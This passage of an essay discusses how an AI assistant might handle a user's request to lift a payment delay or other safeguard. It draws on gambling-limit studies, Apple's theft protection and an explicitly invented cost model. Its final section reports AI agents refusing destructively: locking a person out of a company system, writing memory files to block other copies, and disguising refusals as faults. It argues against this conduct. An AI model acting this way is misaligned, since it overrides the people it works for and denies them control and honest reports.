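A second channel catches an impostor only if the impostor doesn't also control it. A code sent to a stolen phone proves nothing, and neither does a confirmation link sent to a mailbox the assistant can open, since an attacker who has misled the assistant could have it click the link. MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* (2026) describes a version of this problem that Apple had to deal with. Thieves would watch a victim type a passcode and then steal the phone, and they could use the passcode to empty bank accounts. Away from home or work, iPhones with Stolen Device Protection on now require a face or fingerprint scan to access saved passwords and don't accept the passcode instead.

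The second prompt should show the amount, the recipient and the safeguard the user is lifting. A bare "Approve this request?" on another device is as easy to approve without thinking as a prompt in the chat. Hossain and colleagues also tie each approval to the details the person reviewed, so the assistant has to ask again if the account number changes afterwards.

### Quick to tighten, slow to loosen

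Gambling regulators have years of experience with people who set limits and later want them lifted. Many require gambling sites to apply a stricter limit at once but make customers wait for a looser one. *Limit-setting in online gambling* (Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the law in 30 European countries. Wherever the law dealt with such changes, lower limits took effect immediately or as soon as possible, and higher limits took effect after 24 hours to seven days. Germany and Italy had the seven-day wait. The European Commission recommends at least 24 hours.

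Britain also requires confirmation. Under the Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards*, a customer who asks for a higher limit must wait 24 hours and then confirm the request, or the old limit continues. The regulator has also narrowed what operators may call a deposit limit, but it postponed that change from June to September 30, 2026, according to SBC News' *Commission pushes back deposit limit deadline in midst of UK affordability debate* (2026).

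Apple uses the same asymmetry against thieves. Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* explains that someone away from a familiar place must pass a face or fingerprint scan, wait an hour and pass another scan to change the account password. Turning off the protection away from a familiar place also takes an hour, so a thief can't begin by removing it. The delay may end early if the phone arrives somewhere familiar. Users can apply the delay everywhere, but iPhone Life's *How to Turn Off Security Delay on iPhone in Seconds* points out that they must then wait an hour to change that setting back.

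The best-controlled evidence on how well such rules work is discouraging, though it doesn't test the delay itself. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) followed 4,328 new customers of a gambling site for 90 days. The site randomly assigned some of them to see a prompt to set a deposit limit. Of the customers who saw the prompt while registering, 45.0% set a limit, compared with 6.5% of those who saw no prompt. But the prompted customers lost as much money as the others.

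Every customer in the trial faced the same seven-day wait to raise or remove a limit, so the trial tested only the invitation to set limits, which didn't reduce losses. Customers could choose any amount, and half of them gambled on three days or fewer, which left little for a limit to prevent. Despite the wait, between 29% and 41% of the limit-setters in each group raised or removed their limits within the 90 days, a finding more relevant to waivers. They lost more than those who left their limits alone, but raising a limit may not have caused the extra losses, since heavier gamblers have more reason to raise one. Heirene, Vanichkina and Gainsbury found in data on 39,853 Australian betting accounts that the most common change to a deposit limit was an increase.

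When a customer in the Finnish trial reached the limit, the site declined the deposit and added, "Click here to change the limit." An assistant should not repeat this mistake by responding to a blocked payment with an offer to remove the block, when the user is most likely to accept.

Some evidence is more encouraging. Marionneau and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which gamblers who could not exceed their limits cut their spending more than gamblers who could. GGB News' *Study: To Lower Risks, Pause Gambling Sessions* describes research on 2,021 players at British online casinos who had to take 60-minute breaks. After a break, 41% of the high-volume players made no more deposits that day and 44.9% placed no more bets. Some of them would have stopped anyway, so these percentages overstate the break's effect.

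Longer commitments have a different weakness, which is that people can get around them. Sweden lets people exclude themselves from every licensed gambling operator for one, three, six or twelve months. Håkansson and Komzia (2023), in *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, surveyed 1,505 people who had gambled in the past year. Of the 135 who had excluded themselves, 65 had gambled during the exclusion. The researchers point to foreign websites as a particular problem, because the Swedish system can't block them. The survey didn't measure whether these people gambled less than they otherwise would have, so the exclusion may still have helped. But it shows how readily people get around a barrier that leaves other routes open. The TRANSFER user could likewise get around a delay in the assistant by using the bank app on the same phone.

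Few people use these tools unprompted. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes an analysis of almost 50,000 gamblers, 1.31% of whom set a voluntary limit. High-intensity players who set one cut their spending more than players without a limit, but they may already have intended to cut down.

These studies suggest how to design an overnight hold on payments, though none of them measured what happens when an assistant imposes one. If the TRANSFER user writes "make it $200 from now on", the assistant should apply the lower limit at once. If they ask to remove the wait, the change should take effect a day later, and the assistant should explain this delay when the user first sets the rule.

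Tightening a safeguard can also be a mistake. A user may type a limit of $50 instead of $500, or a controlling partner may dictate the limit. A short period for undoing a new restriction, say ten minutes with no payment pending, would let the user correct the typo without giving a tempted user an easy way around the limit. It wouldn't help a user whose partner dictated the limit, because that user needs a private way to change it.

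A delay protects against an impostor only if the real user finds out in time. Apple's one-hour delay gives the owner a chance to mark the phone as lost. The assistant should likewise tell the user on their other devices that a $4,000 payment is waiting, and let them cancel it with one tap.

### What obeying, asking and refusing cost

Invented figures for TRANSFER illustrate how much these responses can differ in cost. Suppose that users would regret 3% of such requests and that each regretted payment loses $4,000. Obeying every request then costs an average of $120 per request (0.03 × $4,000). If refusing a sound request costs the user $60 in trouble and missed opportunities, refusing every request costs an average of $58.20 (0.97 × $60).

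A confirmation in the chat that catches 13.6% of the bad requests, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command, leaves an average loss of $103.68. A second channel that catches 80% leaves $24. The cost of asking comes on top of each. In general, asking beats obeying if

p × L × d > k,

where p is the share of requests that users would regret, L is the loss from each, d is the share of bad requests that the question catches, and k is the cost of asking. Here the chat question is worth asking if it costs the user less than $16.32 in time and patience, and the second channel if it costs less than $96. The second channel also beats refusing if it costs less than $34.20.

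The ranking depends on the figures. The table assumes that asking costs $0.50 in the chat and $2 through a second channel. All the inputs are invented except the 13.6%.

| Request | Obey | Ask in the chat | Ask by a second channel | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRANSFER, as above | $120.00 | $104.18 | $26.00 | $58.20 |
| $4,000 to a landlord the user pays every month; users regret 1 in 2,000 | $2.00 | $2.23 | $2.40 | $59.97 |
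| A $40 order; users regret 3%, and refusing a sound order costs $5 | $1.20 | $1.54 | $2.24 | $4.85 |
| TRANSFER, but refusing a sound request costs $2,000 | $120.00 | $104.18 | $26.00 | $1,940.00 |
| TRANSFER with several signs of fraud; users would regret 40% | $1,600.00 | $1,382.90 | $322.00 | $36.00 |

Obeying at once is best in the landlord and $40 order cases, because even a good question is a greater burden than the losses it would prevent. Most everyday waivers are probably like this.

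The same comparison works for a delay. If waiting a day costs $10 when a request is sound, and half of the users who would have regretted paying drop the request overnight, the average cost is $60 + $9.70, or $69.70. If four-fifths of them drop it, the average cost is $33.70. So the case for waiting depends heavily on how many people change their minds, and also on how urgent the payment is.

The 80% figure for the second channel is the most doubtful, because it depends on why requests go wrong. Suppose half of the regretted requests come from impostors and half from hasty users, and the second channel catches 95% of the impostors but only 15% of the hasty users. It then catches 55% overall and leaves $54, which is hardly better than refusing. If a caller is deceiving the real user, the channel may catch almost nothing. The 13.6% figure is also doubtful, because it comes from people judging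 a software agent's commands, and people may be even less willing to reject their own requests.

The model also omits sound requests that a check would stop, although the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study rejected some legitimate actions under every kind of prompt. It treats each question as independent, but frequent questions make people less careful. If the catch rate falls to 5%, as it did late in Anthropic's sessions, the chat question saves only $6. The model counts a refused payment as prevented, but the user may still make it through the bank's app. The $120 loss is also an average over 100 users, of whom 97 lose nothing and three lose $4,000 each, which could be ruinous for some of them.

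Most seriously, the calculation ignores a person's right to spend their own money and whether they asked for the protection. On cost alone, as the last row of the table shows, the assistant should refuse everyone whose request looks suspicious, even though 60% of them have good reasons to pay. The calculation is a reasonable way to decide whether a question is worth asking, but a poor way to decide whether to overrule someone, and in TRANSFER the user has already said what should happen if they insist.

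### Doing less than the user asked

Sometimes the assistant can give the user most of what they want without fully lifting the safeguard. In INBOX, it can move the listed mail to the trash now and leave permanent deletion for later. In REPOSITORY, if the user does ask to turn off the checks, the assistant can do so on a separate copy of the code and leave them on for the version other people use. In TRANSFER, it can fill in the payment, confirm the account details with the user and schedule it for tomorrow night.

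The TRANSFER user could also send a $500 deposit tonight and the rest after the wait, which may keep a seller from offering the car to someone else. Unlike splitting the payment into eight, this leaves most of the money subject to the wait. The assistant should be careful about suggesting a deposit if there are signs of fraud, because a scammer could still take the $500.

Waiving a rule once is a good default when the user's words leave the scope open. Someone who writes "skip the wait, this is the dealer I told you about" has given a reason that covers one payment. If the assistant reads this too narrowly, the user has to repeat the request next time, but reading it too broadly removes a protection the user may believe they still have. A request like "stop asking me about newsletters" clearly covers future newsletters too, so the assistant should not limit it to today's.

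Leaving the act to the user is sensible when the assistant can't resolve its doubts and the user can act without the assistant's help. A programmer can run a blocked command themselves in a few seconds. But some users can't easily use a screen or keyboard and rely on the assistant to operate their bank's website. Telling them to do it themselves amounts to a refusal. They need a different arrangement, made in advance, such as a phone call to a person they trust.

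### Recording the waiver

After a user lifts a safeguard, the assistant needs a record of how far the waiver goes, when it ends, and what applies afterwards. For a single payment, it could write:

> The one-day wait does not apply to one payment of $4,000 to the car dealer, account ending 2217. The user wrote "skip the wait for the car" on June 12 at 9:40 a.m. This exception ends when the payment goes through, or at midnight. The wait then applies again to every payment over $500.

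The assistant should store a one-time exception next to the safeguard and leave the safeguard's wording unchanged. If it rewrites the rule as "hold payments over $500, except for cars", the exception becomes permanent, and the user may not notice until an assistant pays for another car. To make a permanent change, the assistant should replace the old rule openly and keep the old wording so that the user can restore it.

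A waiver can expire at an event, a time or both. Events fit the user's purpose better, but some never happen. If the user turns off the test checks "for this release" and then cancels the release, the checks could stay off indefinitely, so the record needs a date as well. It also needs a rule for retries. If the release fails because of a network fault, the waiver should cover a second attempt, unless someone has changed the code since the user approved the waiver.

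A new instruction may also conflict with more of the user's rules than they remember. "Delete all newsletters without asking" contradicts "ask before deleting anything", and perhaps "keep every receipt", since some shops put receipts in their newsletters. *Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that searches a stored list of instructions for possible conflicts with a new one and highlights them, so the user can review them before asking the program to change anything. In a study with 12 people, half reviewed the conflicts first and then fixed them one at a time, although the program could have revised the whole list for them. Participants felt more in control than with an ordinary chat-based editor and didn't report significantly more work. The study was very small, but the approach suits waivers, where the assistant could show the two affected rules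 and ask which the user means to change.

Users also forget exceptions. British gambling sites must prompt active customers to review their accounts at least every six months. An assistant could likewise show users their current safeguards and exceptions twice a year, at a time when nothing is waiting for approval.

### Declining without working against the user

If the assistant declines, it should stop and say so. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to agents that go further and act against the person they work for. One agent locked someone out of their company's AI system for more than 24 hours. Others have written memory files to stop other copies of themselves from completing a task.

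Besides the harm to the user, the post gives a practical reason to avoid this. An outsider can deliberately show an agent whatever makes it refuse. If an assistant freezes accounts whenever it suspects a crime, an attacker can plant a file that makes the user look guilty, and the assistant will freeze the user's accounts. A wrong refusal that only leaves a task undone is much easier to recover from. hadad accepts that there may be extreme exceptions, and that a provider may ban an account or notify the authorities, but wants the provider, not the agent, to make those decisions.

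Holding the TRANSFER payment for a day is compatible with this, since the user asked for the hold and keeps control of the money. Changing the bank password "to be safe", canceling the user's card or phoning their sister would not be, unless the user had also asked for it. Notes for later sessions should likewise record the user's own rule, such as "The user wants a day's wait on payments over $500", and not turn one night's doubt into a ban, such as "do not let this user pay the car dealer".

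The assistant must not disguise the refusal. If it blames a technical fault, or works so slowly that the deadline passes, the user can't correct the assistant's mistaken suspicion or look for another way to pay. It could instead write, "I haven't sent the $4,000. Under the rule you set last week, it can go at 11 p.m. tomorrow, and you can cancel it before then. Has something urgent come up?"

The assistant should not volunteer that the bank's app would send the money tonight. Doing so would undercut the wait, much as the gambling site's link did, and would help a fraudster who was dictating the messages. But if the user asks whether they can still pay through the bank, the assistant should tell them the truth, because they asked it to hold the payment, not to mislead them about their own account.
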